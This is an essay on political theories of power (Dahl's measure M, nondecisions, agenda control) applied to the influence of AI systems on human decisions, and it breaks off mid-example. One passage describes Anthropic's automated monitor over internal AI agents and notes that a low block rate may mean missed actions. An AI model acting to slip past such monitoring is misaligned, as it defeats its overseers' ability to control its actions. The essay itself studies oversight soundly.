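# Theories of Social Power Applied to Humans and AI Systems

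## What power is and how political scientists came to divide it

Power, in the social sciences, is a capacity to produce effects on or through other people. Since the 1950s, political scientists, sociologists and philosophers have disagreed about how to define it and, more sharply, about how to find out who has it. Their disagreement grew out of studies of American cities and produced a division of power into three "faces" or "dimensions" that writers on the subject still routinely cite. The same division now also applies to the influence of artificial intelligence (AI) systems on what people decide and what they think is open to decision.

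### Power over, power to and power as a disposition

The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl remarked in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that so many people at so many times have felt the need for the word that one is tempted to suppose the thing exists. People have found it harder to agree on what it is. In a 2025 preface published by the magazine Circus Bazaar, the social theorist Steven Lukes gives about the barest definition possible: the capacity of some source to produce effects of some kind. That definition covers horse power and brain power as well as political power, so scholars of politics use narrower ones.

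Power over is a relation in which one party can get another to do, believe or want what they otherwise would not. A shop manager who can get an assistant to come in on a Saturday has power over the assistant. Power to is an ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not it affects anyone else. Someone who can mend her own bicycle has the power to mend it. The two often occur together, since the manager's power over the assistant may be part of her power to keep the shop open, but a theory that considers only power to can overlook power over. Lukes (2005) argues in *Power* that this happens in the work of Talcott Parsons and Hannah Arendt, whose definitions link power with collective action and consent.

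Power of either sort is also a disposition, a capacity that exists even when nobody exercises it, just as glass is fragile before it breaks. A head teacher has the power to expel pupils even in a year when she expels none. Theorists have repeatedly overlooked this, including Lukes, who acknowledged in 2005 that the first edition of his book had mistakenly defined power by what happens when someone exercises it. The mistake is tempting because observers can watch someone exercise power but have to infer a capacity from something else.

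### The community power debate

The sociologist Floyd Hunter had been a social worker in Atlanta. His agency dismissed him in 1948 after he let Henry Wallace, the former vice president, give an anti-segregation speech in its building. Hunter went to graduate school partly to make sense of such experiences, and in 1953 he published *Community Power Structure*. The book opens by observing that policies on vital matters seemed to appear suddenly, and that most citizens could not tell where they had come from or who was behind them.

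Domhoff describes in *Atlanta* how Hunter approached this problem. Hunter gathered the names of 175 leaders in business, government, civic life and "society", and asked 14 well-informed residents to pick out the top people. He interviewed 27 of the 40 people with the most votes, asking each who the most important leaders were, how well they knew the others, and what the two biggest issues before the city were. The 27 largely endorsed the list but suggested five people the residents had missed, whom Hunter added. He put most of the same questions to 34 black leaders and to 14 planners and welfare workers.

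The people Hunter's informants named were mostly owners, senior executives and corporate lawyers of the big downtown firms. They lived in the same neighborhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. A new policy usually started in conversation among friends at lunch, then passed to other circles of businessmen, perhaps to a private discussion group, and reached the public only when most of it was settled. Hunter found several overlapping groups, with bankers leading on one matter and the utility men on another, and did not claim that one boss or one pyramid ran the city. Of the 26 leaders who answered, 23 named the same downtown growth plan as a main issue, while black leaders named schools and housing.

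This procedure, which sociologists later called the reputational method, can identify people who hold no office and appear in no minutes, but it collects opinions about power. Critics objected that the choice of judges or the wording of the questions might bias the list, and that a reputation might come from newspaper publicity or a single success. In 1958 Dahl raised a more basic objection to both Hunter and C. Wright Mills, whose *The Power Elite* (1956) had made a similar case about the whole country. He complained that neither man had examined a series of actual decisions. Dahl argued that to test whether an elite rules, a researcher must first identify a definite group, then find a fair sample of key decisions on which its preferences conflict with those of others, and then see whether the group regularly wins.

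Later research supported Hunter more than that criticism would suggest. M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist who published a restudy of Atlanta in 1964, identified 23 of Hunter's top 27 names. He also found that most people with a reputation for influence had been influential in at least one of the areas he examined. Domhoff, who openly sides with Hunter, calls this a complete vindication. The findings do show that reputation was a fair guide to who took part and had some influence in Atlanta, but interviews about reputation cannot show whether those people could beat determined opposition.

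Dahl ran his own test in New Haven, Connecticut, and published it as *Who Governs?* in 1961. According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a magazine review of the book, he used interviews and public records to identify everyone involved in decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations between 1955 and 1959. For each decision, he recorded whose proposals were adopted, whose failed, and who blocked someone else's. He then counted each person's successes and defeats. Different people succeeded in different areas, and Dahl concluded that New Haven had no single ruling group. Money, social standing, knowledge and public office were all unequally spread, but no one group had all of them. The mayor and his aides took the initiative on new programs. Political scientists use the term pluralism for this view of power as spread among competing groups.

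Anyone can check Dahl's tally against the record, and it shows when a person with a grand reputation loses every vote. But its findings for New Haven are less secure than the method makes them look. For *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff went back to archives and to Dahl's interview transcripts. Dahl had found only 24 people who were on both his list of 231 social notables and his list of 238 economic notables. Domhoff instead defined the upper class by membership of three clubs, and found that 56 percent of 319 local directors and law partners belonged to at least one. In one of Dahl's interviews, a member of the redevelopment staff said that nothing got done in town without the approval of the largest bank, and Dahl's assistant noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter. But the remark is one informed person's opinion about who has power, which is the sort of evidence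 Dahl had set out to replace. The shared clubs show that businessmen could easily coordinate, but not that they got their way.

A deeper problem is that even a careful count of decisions misses some uses of power. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) agreed with Dahl's camp about the faults of Hunter's camp, but thought that both camps' approaches and assumptions had settled their conclusions in advance. They argued that power has two faces and that political scientists had seen only the one that shows in decisions. People also exercise power when they keep an awkward question from ever coming up. A researcher who starts from the list of decided issues cannot see this, because such questions are not on the list. Lukes adds that Dahl declared New Haven's politics open to any dissatisfied group after studying only groups that had got in.

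Bachrach and Baratz also set a limit on their own account. Under pressure from the pluralists, they conceded that a researcher needs some sign of conflict, even if it is only a grievance that people voice in private but cannot get heard. If there is no grievance, the researcher must presume that people really do agree. They wrote that judging whether such agreement is genuine is perhaps a problem for a philosopher.

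In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes argued that the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising, by shaping what people believe and want so that they accept their place. Treating the absence of complaint as consensus, he argued, rules out manipulation by definition. He called Dahl's approach one-dimensional and Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional, and added a third dimension to cover people who comply willingly but against their real interests. His argument may apply to New Haven. Stone (2009), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, notes that Dahl's account of the city assumed a system of beliefs that all its major groups shared. Dahl treated those beliefs as the setting for politics, but on Lukes's view they might themselves be a result of power.

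Lukes also explained why the earlier writers had insisted on visible conflict. To say that A exercised power over B is to say that B would otherwise have acted or thought differently. Checking this requires a counterfactual test, a comparison of what happened with what would have happened without A's action. Open conflict provides part of the answer, because if A and B wanted different things and A won, one can fairly assume that B would otherwise have acted differently. Without open conflict, the researcher has to find other grounds for saying what B would have done, and has to identify how A prevented it. The third dimension covers cases that the other approaches miss, but evidence for any particular case is much harder to get.

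### What the debate was about

In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, David Baldwin, a political scientist who works on power in international relations, argues that the debate over power concerned how to study communities and never touched Dahl's abstract definition. He is rejecting the usual account, in which each writer improved on the last by showing that the previous definition of power was too narrow. In his 1957 article, Dahl defined A's power over B as how far A can get B to act in ways that B otherwise wouldn't. Bachrach and Baratz never cite the article. They attack one of the six measures of influence in Dahl's *Who Governs?*, the one that counts successful proposals and vetoes, and the other five got little attention from anybody. Lukes describes his three "views" as ways of identifying cases of power in the real world, which Baldwin takes to mean that they are measuring instruments.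 Baldwin also points out that Dahl, whose view of power is supposedly one-dimensional, had once shown how to derive some 14,000 types of influence.

Lukes has granted part of this. In 2015 he wrote that Dahl's 1957 definition does cover the second and third faces but is too broad to be the idea that guided the research in New Haven. He also rejects the comparison with measuring instruments. Baldwin seems to be right about the wording of the definition, since someone who keeps a proposal from being heard, or who brings others to stop wanting it, has got them to do something they would not otherwise have done. But Lukes is right that a definition covering every route to compliance does not help a researcher decide where to look, and in practice Dahl looked mainly at decisions. Both can be right if the three dimensions are places to look for one kind of relation. In that case, a researcher who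 finds nothing in the first dimension has learned nothing about the other two.

### The question about AI

Suppose a city council votes on a new bus network. One AI system drafted the options that officials gave the council, another summarized residents' letters, and many of those residents had asked a chatbot how the plan would affect their street before they wrote. Dahl's tally would record the council members' wins and losses, and Hunter's judges would probably name people. Influence over the result may still have moved to the AI systems, even though people held every office and cast every vote. This could happen without a visible seizure of control, such as a coup. But if officials would have drafted the same options and residents would have written the same letters without AI, the systems only saved time and influence did not move.

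Hin-Yan Liu's article *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is an early attempt to apply Lukes's scheme to such questions. Liu describes a two-part challenge. First, AI creates a new type of power relationship at three levels, which he matches roughly to Lukes's dimensions: it displaces some everyday decisions of individuals and groups; it affects how a society develops, and with that its rights, values and aspirations; and it may threaten humanity's existence. Second, AI weakens people's means of checking power and tends to make them feel inferior.

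Liu's levels match Lukes's dimensions only loosely. The dimensions differ in how power works, whether by winning decisions, controlling the agenda or shaping what people want, while the levels differ mainly in how much is at stake. A threat to human existence need not involve anyone's wants, and a chatbot can shape one person's wants about something trivial. Liu's second prong carries over better, because it concerns the procedures and institutions people would use to resist a power once they had noticed it. The legal scholar Veitch (2025) similarly argues that AI increasingly exceeds what even rigorous legal and political regimes can hold to account. But he also argues that AI's development depends on a combination of economic and legal power, which directs attention to the people and firms behind the systems.

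That leaves open who has the power. Baldwin reads Dahl's definition as requiring intention, because to "get" someone to do something ordinarily means to do so on purpose, and whether AI systems have purposes is disputed. Lukes dropped the requirement of intention in 1974, but his 2025 preface still denies that machines and algorithms have power. "AI's power" therefore refers provisionally to influence that runs through an AI system, whether the power rightly belongs to the system itself, the company that trained it or the official who deployed it.

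## Power to decide: whose choice prevails

Decision power is getting one's way when people openly make a choice. An AI system that advises officials could acquire it even if every official remains free to ignore the advice. Whether it has depends on how much the advice changes their decisions, and Dahl's 1957 article contains a way to quantify that change.

### Dahl's measure

Dahl begins with two examples. In the first, he stands on a street corner and commands all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but most people would think him mad if he claimed power over the drivers, who would have kept right anyway. In the second, a policeman stands at an intersection where most traffic goes straight ahead, and he changes what the drivers do by ordering them to turn.

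Dahl thinks a useful description of a power relation between A and B has four parts. The base is whatever A can draw on to affect B, such as a president's veto or control over appointments. The means is what A does with the base, such as threatening a veto or promising someone a judgeship. The scope is the set of B's responses that A can affect. The amount is how far A's action changes the probability of a response. The base is inert until A uses it, so a list of someone's resources does not show how much power they have.

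Dahl writes the amount as M, from the German *Macht* (power):

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

The upright bar means "given that". Dahl's example is a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M reaches its maximum of 1 when B always does x if A acts and never does x if A doesn't. M can also fall below zero, for example if a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably make his son go swimming instead. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, points out that a father who expects defiance can use it by asking for the opposite of what he wants.

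In a hypothetical benefits office, officials refuse 70 percent of a group of claims when an AI system advises refusal, and 40 percent of the same claims when they see no advice. The system's advice has an M of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.3 with respect to refusals. The system's base might be the records it can search and the trust officials place in it. Its means is a recommendation on a screen, and its scope covers decisions on claims but not, for example, hiring.

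The comparison must use the same claims, or claims that differ only by chance. Dahl assumes that nothing else relevant in Jones's life changes when he makes the threat. If the system advises refusal mainly on weak claims, comparing those with all the other claims would make the advice seem to cause refusals that were due to the claims' weakness. An office could avoid this by randomly choosing which files reach officials with a recommendation attached.

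The result also depends on what the system's advice is compared with. Suppose a senior colleague used to advise on these claims and also moved the refusal rate from 40 to 70 percent. The system has an M of 0.3 compared with no advice, but an M of zero compared with the colleague, because the same share of claimants is refused either way. Influence has still moved from a person to a machine, and a study of that shift has to record who gives the advice as well as how many decisions change.

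Dahl deliberately limited power to relations among people, including offices and governments as well as individuals, so treating an AI system as A goes beyond his account. M can still be calculated in the same way. Dahl says explicitly that M does not depend on what A intends, regardless of whether Baldwin is right about the word "get". A positive M for a system's advice shows that the advice changes decisions, but not whether the system or its owner has the power.

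### Tracing a decision to its origin

Dahl adds two conditions that rule out false cases of power. There must be some connection between A and B, so a recommendation that an official never opened cannot have influenced her. A's action must also come before B's response. Dahl illustrates the second condition with a company president who announces new policies, with which his top officials immediately comply. The president seems to run the firm until someone discovers that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of these policies to him first. Dahl thought a record of when each Soviet leader took a position on an issue would similarly reveal a great deal about who was in charge.

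AI systems often leave better records than sales departments do. A log can show whether an official marked a claim for refusal before or after the recommendation appeared on her screen, and the version history of a policy paper can show that a minister's new idea began as a model's draft. Checking these records is probably the easiest way to notice that the power to decide has shifted without anyone openly taking it.

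But coming first is necessary, not sufficient. The sales head may propose whatever he knows the president wants to hear. An official may decide to refuse a claim and then ask a chatbot for reasons, so that the model's text appears in the file before her formal decision. An investigator would have to read her request as well as the reply to see that she had already decided.

### Why agreement is not power

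When Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954, he found that a tally can be badly misleading. They wanted to compare how often the Senate passed measures a senator had worked for with how often it passed measures he had worked against. Nobody had recorded what senators did before each vote, so the researchers used the senators' own votes. Dahl saw that a senator who took no position beforehand and voted the way he expected the majority to vote would rank at the top. He called this the problem of the chameleon. A satellite, his term for a senator who always copied one powerful colleague, would rank as high as that colleague while influencing nobody.

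A model that a developer has trained on an office's past decisions is close to a chameleon by design, because the training rewards it for predicting what the officials would have done. If it succeeds completely, the officials will agree with every recommendation and M will be zero. (Someone who always gets what they want because others happen to want it too is lucky, which theorists distinguish from being powerful.)

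In the invented benefits office, officials refuse 70 of every 100 claims that the system advises them to refuse, but they would have refused 40 of those anyway, so the advice accounts for a net 30. A manager who reported the 70 percent agreement rate as the system's influence would overstate it. A high rate of overrides is also poor evidence that people are still in control. Suppose that officials would refuse 5 percent of another group of claims on their own, and 40 percent when the system advises it. They reject the advice more often than they accept it, yet M is 0.35, higher than the 0.30 in the first group.

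Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that certain advanced AI systems have become "de facto centers of power" with decision-making power of their own. They mention systems that screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute trades with little human involvement. These examples show that software produces decisions, but not that its choices prevail over anyone else's. In the loan example, showing that would require comparing the system's decisions with those the bank's staff or earlier rules would have produced. A bank that sets the criteria and can switch the system off may be using it to carry out its own choices at lower cost.

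### How large the power is

Even when M is measured well, it does not show how much a power matters. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday exam almost without fail, while the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought no one could say who had more power, because no valid scale combines the range of responses, the number of people and the change in probability.

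Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, proposes three dimensions for judging how significant a power is. Degree is how substantial and robust A's effects on B are, from choosing which advertisements B sees to deciding whether B lives. Scope is how much of B's life and how many of B's choices A can affect, which is broader than Dahl's use of the word. Concentration is how many people A has power over, and the degree and scope of that power over each person. M fits mostly under degree but covers only part of it. An M of 0.3 over benefit refusals matters more than an M of 0.9 over the color of the office walls, because M measures the chance that a decision changes and not how the decision affects people.

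An AI system can most easily exceed a human adviser in the concentration of its power. A persuasive supervisor with an M of 0.5 over 200 refusals changes about 100 of them. A system with an M of only 0.3 that advises every benefits office in a country on 100,000 similar claims changes about 30,000. Supervisors in different offices have different prejudices, which may partly offset one another, while a fault in a single system shifts decisions in the same direction in every office.

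Lazar gives the example of someone who can shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a percent. That person has very little power over any one voter but could decide the election. Suppose a million voters decide independently, and each is equally likely to vote either way. If an adviser raises each voter's chance of supporting one candidate from 50 to 50.5 percent, M for any single voter is 0.005. The candidate can expect about 505,000 votes to 495,000, a margin far larger than chance would produce, so her chance of winning rises from about half to near certainty. M for the result is therefore about 0.5, a hundred times larger than for any single voter. The actual effect would be smaller, because real voters' choices are correlated and few elections are so close. The example still shows that researchers who survey users might find hardly any influence on anyone and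 miss a large influence on the outcome.

### Five votes and one adviser

The same gap between people and outcomes appears in much smaller bodies, such as a committee of five that decides by majority, in which each member is equally likely to vote yes or no. A member is decisive when her vote settles the result, which happens if the other four split two against two. Six of the 16 ways those four can vote are even splits, so each member has a 0.375 probability of being decisive.

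Suppose two members always follow the same AI system's advice, forming a bloc with two votes, while the other three decide for themselves. Those three can vote in eight combinations. The bloc is decisive when one or two of them vote yes, which happens in six of the eight, or 0.75. Each of the three faces the bloc and two other members, who can also vote in eight combinations. That member is decisive only when the bloc votes one way and both of the others vote the opposite way, which happens in two of the eight, or 0.25. The committee's rules have not changed, and an observer would still see five people discussing and voting as before. If a third member starts following the advice, the bloc has a majority and the last two members are never decisive.

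| | Each independent member | Bloc that follows the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent members | 6 of 16 (0.375) | none |
| Two members follow the advice | 2 of 8 (0.25) | 6 of 8 (0.75) |
| Three members follow the advice | 0 | always decisive (1) |

A proposal passes in seven of eight combinations when the advice favors it and in one of eight when the advice opposes it. The difference, 0.75, is the bloc's figure, and it matches the comparison Dahl wanted to make for senators.

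Riker describes another measure, by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, which takes every order in which members might join the winning side and counts how often each member casts the vote that completes the majority. By this measure, each of the five members starts with one fifth of the power. If two of them vote as a bloc, the bloc has one half and each of the others has one sixth. Riker also shows that this kind of measure and Dahl's can give completely different results. If three voters have equal chances of affecting the outcome and no effect on one another, each has a third of the power by Shapley and Shubik's measure, but none has power over another by Dahl's.

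The committee example shows why both ideas are useful. A system's advice can change the outcome only by changing how some members vote. M measures that change, and the voting rule determines how much it affects the outcome. The example also assumes that the two followers would otherwise have voted independently. If, before the system arrived, they had nearly always voted together and the way it would have advised, they were already a bloc and the advice added little.

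### Experiments with officials, judges and doctors

A common worry about decision-makers who use algorithms is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice even when other evidence points against it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that cast doubt on it. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, found the same, but participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, which the researchers call selective adherence.

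The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. It again found no automation bias, and this time it found no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test this.

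The experiments compared an algorithm with a human expert and found no difference, so M could be large for both or zero for both. These null results count against the idea that officials defer to a machine because it is a machine. Showing that the machine's advice has no effect would require a comparison with no advice.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, made that comparison. A judge deciding whether to release people before trial received a computed risk assessment only in randomly chosen cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) that the assessment made little difference to the judge's decisions overall. They found weak signs that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky. In a later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Eli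 Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate.

This is good evidence that algorithmic advice can leave an official's decisions largely unchanged, even after months of use. But an average effect near zero can hide effects that cancel out. If advice to detain raised detentions by ten percentage points in half of a court's cases, and advice to release lowered them by ten percentage points in the other half, the total number of detentions would stay the same while about one decision in ten changed. Researchers therefore have to calculate M separately for each kind of recommendation.

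Doctors in a more recent experiment were more easily swayed. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI. All of them could consult a language model's recommendations, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Physicians who saw only sound advice scored about 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 73 percent for those who saw some bad advice, although they were free to ignore it and consult ordinary medical sources.

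Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than the overall gap of 12 points. But the experiment was small and used written cases where nobody's health was at risk. It also compared bad advice with good advice, much as Dahl compared what a senator works for with what he works against, so it cannot show how the physicians would have done without advice. That baseline may also shift over time if people who rely on advice lose the skill to work without it.

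The three studies give no single figure for how much power advice has. The Dutch and Wisconsin studies tested predictive algorithms, which output a score or a prediction. A language model can also generate arguments for its recommendation, which may be one reason the physicians followed its incorrect advice. However, no experiment here compares the two kinds of advice on the same decisions.

### Who leads research at Anthropic

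In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). The figure sounds like a direct measure of whose choices prevail.

Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction, and Anthropic places more than 90 percent of its research and development at that level or higher. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic places none of the work it measured at AL5.

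The scale therefore measures who does the work and how closely people direct it. A contractor who builds a house from the owner's brief does nearly all the work, but the owner may still get exactly the house she wanted. At AL4 a person still chooses the task, so in Dahl's terms a human starts the sequence. Claude presumably makes many smaller choices, such as which method to try or which result to pursue, and some may affect what the company builds. The index does not separate these choices from work that any competent researcher would have done the same way.

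There are also doubts about the measurement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic worked from internal records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic says its own models made the ratings. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and found that the company's staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Work records avoid some of those problems because they do not rely on people's impressions of their own productivity, but outsiders still cannot check the ratings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of automation that also cover its effects on oversight, which could show whether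 people's ability to supervise the research keeps pace with it.

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that the company analyzed. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reached a human. So software does most of the supervision at this scale. The low rate of blocked actions might mean that the agents do what the company wants or that the monitor misses actions it should block, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

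An older figure is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, its staff's interventions per session with Claude Code, its programming tool, fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company describes this as users granting Claude more autonomy. People would step in less if they were giving up control or if the tool had become better at doing what they asked. A more informative test would have researchers write down their preferred next step before seeing Claude's, then record which of the two the team carried out and how often the researchers changed their minds.

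### A minister with no decisions to make

Albania's AI system Diella is the opposite case, with a grand title and little sign of influence. It began as a chatbot for helping citizens use government services online. Prime Minister Edi Rama then made it minister of state for artificial intelligence, with a role in public procurement, and parliament approved his cabinet on September 18, 2025. Diella's avatar appeared on a screen in the chamber and promised decisions free of favoritism and corruption.

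A year later, the newspaper ABC Color reported in *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) that Diella had no ministry building, staff or budget of its own. An investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network had found its role in public tenders still unclear. The head of the Public Procurement Agency said that the project was "still in development" and that those responsible had barely finished writing its technical specifications. Rama nevertheless presented Diella to the UN General Assembly on September 25, 2026. According to the headline of Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that his government created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

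In Dahl's terms, a ministerial title is a base of power, which has no effect until someone uses it. If no tender has yet depended on Diella's judgment, its power has no scope, and M, Dahl's measure of the amount of power, cannot be calculated. The people who build and run the system are better placed to influence procurement. Prosecutors allege that managers of the state agency responsible for Diella rigged tenders for a criminal group, and the agency's director is under house arrest, though there is no indication that anyone used Diella's platform to do it.

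The title has legal consequences, because the government has never named a person to answer for Diella's decisions. Opposition members of parliament challenged the presidential decrees behind the appointment in the Constitutional Court. According to Radio Nacional's *Sot mblidhet Gjykata Kushtetuese për Diellën*, they argued that the president had appointed a minister who lacks the qualities the office requires.

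Albania is also trying out AI modules in the legal departments of its administration and plans to extend them to every level, Rama has said, according to the Bulgarian news report *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект*. Unlike Diella, these modules have no avatar or cabinet seat, but if officials come to rely on them for legal advice, the modules are more likely than Diella to affect what the state decides. The government could test for this effect by withholding the advice on some files at random.

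## Power over the agenda: what never comes up for decision

Researchers can calculate Dahl's M only where somebody has made a decision. Agenda power works earlier, by determining which issues and options come up for decision. An AI system could acquire this power without anyone losing a vote. For example, if its summary of residents' letters leaves out complaints about night buses, council members still choose freely among the options in front of them, without knowing that anything is missing.

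### Nondecisions and the mobilization of bias

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that every form of political organization favors some conflicts and suppresses others. He called this the "mobilization of bias". For example, a council that accepts only written objections favors people who write easily, even if nobody chose the rule for that reason.

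*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) turned this idea into a concept for research. Nondecision-making occurs when a community's dominant values, accepted rules, power relations among groups or instruments of force prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This is different from deciding to do nothing. A council that debates a smoke ordinance and rejects it has made a decision, which Dahl could have counted, but if nobody dares to mention smoke, there is no decision to count.

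Their example comes from a study by the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman of a small town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet because they foresaw how the town's leaders would respond. They knew that the town held rural values, that it settled every issue by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. The administrators' decision to keep quiet was the only decision anyone made about the grievances.

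The same article defines power more narrowly than most later writers do. A has power over B only if they disagree and B complies for fear of a penalty. An AI-written summary that omits a complaint does not fit this definition, because it threatens nobody and its reader does not know of any demand to comply with. Bachrach and Baratz would probably have called deliberate omission manipulation, which they classed with force because it leaves the other person no choice. But their account of nondecision-making also covers the accepted rules of the game, and a summarizing tool's settings can function as one of those rules.

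### How Crenson studied an absence

Political scientist Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the classic attempt to study political inaction. Crenson wanted to know why some American cities ignored their dirty air for years. He began with two neighboring steel towns in Indiana, Gary and East Chicago, which had similar populations and similarly bad air. East Chicago passed a pollution control ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

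Since Gary had no decisions about pollution to count in the 1950s, Crenson compared it with East Chicago. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organization when it acted on pollution. Gary had a strong party organization and one dominant employer, U.S. Steel, which had founded the town. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up for a long time, because people expected the company to object. U.S. Steel hardly took a position. One activist recalled executives who agreed that pollution was terrible and then did nothing either way. The people who eventually drafted Gary's ordinance considered what they thought U.S. Steel would accept.

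East Chicago suggests what Gary might have done if its politics had been different. The comparison also assumes that people in Gary would rather not be poisoned, other things being equal. Lukes, who admires the study, defends this assumption. Critics can reply that other things were not equal, since people in Gary may have knowingly put up with smoke to protect their jobs. East Chicago's residents also depended on steel, which weakens that reply, but they did not depend on a single company.

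Comparing two towns also cannot show whether the company or the party organization mattered more. Crenson therefore added a statistical study of 51 cities and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where local leaders thought industry was powerful. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, praised this part's ingenuity but complained that it reduced the cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". Both parts seem necessary, because the comparison of towns describes how people came to keep silent and the larger sample makes it less likely that Gary was a fluke.

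### The objection that nobody can observe a nondecision

In 1963, Bachrach and Baratz considered the objection that nobody can see a nondecision because it is a nonevent. They agreed, but argued that a researcher can observe both the grievance and the values and rules that work against it. In Springdale, for example, Vidich and Bensman had found out what the administrators wanted and why they thought it hopeless to ask.

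In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) argued that the concept of a nondecision rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life and requires data that are hard or impossible to get. He thought that even the available data do not support sensible conclusions about who has power. He also objected that the concept had become too broad. By 1970, Bachrach and Baratz were defining a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger pointed out that this seems to make every victory a nondecision. In their research on Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz had counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They also included a business association's warm support for racial integration, reasoning that it helped keep militant and middle-class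 black residents apart.

Powerful people also keep quiet. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle businessmen whom others had named among the city's most influential people. Most of them favored a "right-to-work" law, which would have restricted compulsory union membership, but were afraid to support it in public. The measure failed. If silence were enough to show that someone else has power, these businessmen would count as powerless.

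Debnam made a different complaint, which bears more directly on AI. He argued that the concept conflates covert control, where someone deliberately keeps an issue off the agenda, with the mobilization of bias, which may arise without anyone intending it and can even work against the people in charge. He thought ordinary research on decisions could cover whatever was worth studying in either. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) replied that he contradicted himself by saying both that researchers can observe such acts by the usual methods and that the acts are nonevents nobody can observe. They also conceded that their own idea of an interest, which relied on grievances people actually feel, might be too narrow.

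Wolfinger's objection succeeds against anyone who infers, merely from a town's lack of open conflict, that someone powerful is keeping issues off the agenda. It is much weaker against a study like Crenson's, which identifies the missing issue, the people it harmed and a similar place where it did come up. AI tools may make such studies easier when governments use software to summarize public comments, because the grievances and the shortlist both exist in writing and a researcher can compare them.

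### Winning by choosing the order or the options

Agenda power can work even when an issue is openly discussed. Two standard models show how someone who controls the agenda can get a preferred result from voters who know all the options in front of them and vote as they please.

Suppose three council members have to choose between a tram, bus lanes and cycle paths. Ana prefers the tram, then bus lanes, then cycle paths. Ben prefers bus lanes, then cycle paths, then the tram. Carla prefers cycle paths, then the tram, then bus lanes. Ana and Carla prefer the tram to bus lanes, Ana and Ben prefer bus lanes to cycle paths, and Ben and Carla prefer cycle paths to the tram. The majority's preferences form a circle, so each option would lose a vote against one of the others.

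If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the person who sets the order also determines the result:

| First vote | Added in the second vote | Result if members vote for what they prefer | Result if members plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram or bus lanes | Cycle paths | Cycle paths | Bus lanes |
| Bus lanes or cycle paths | Tram | Tram | Cycle paths |
| Tram or cycle paths | Bus lanes | Bus lanes | Tram |

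When members vote for what they prefer, the option that enters last always wins. Members who foresee this can change the result. In the first row, Ana realizes that if the tram wins the first vote, it will lose the final vote to cycle paths, her last choice, so she votes for bus lanes instead. But each order still produces a different winner, so a chair who expects members to plan ahead can choose the one that leads to the result the chair wants.

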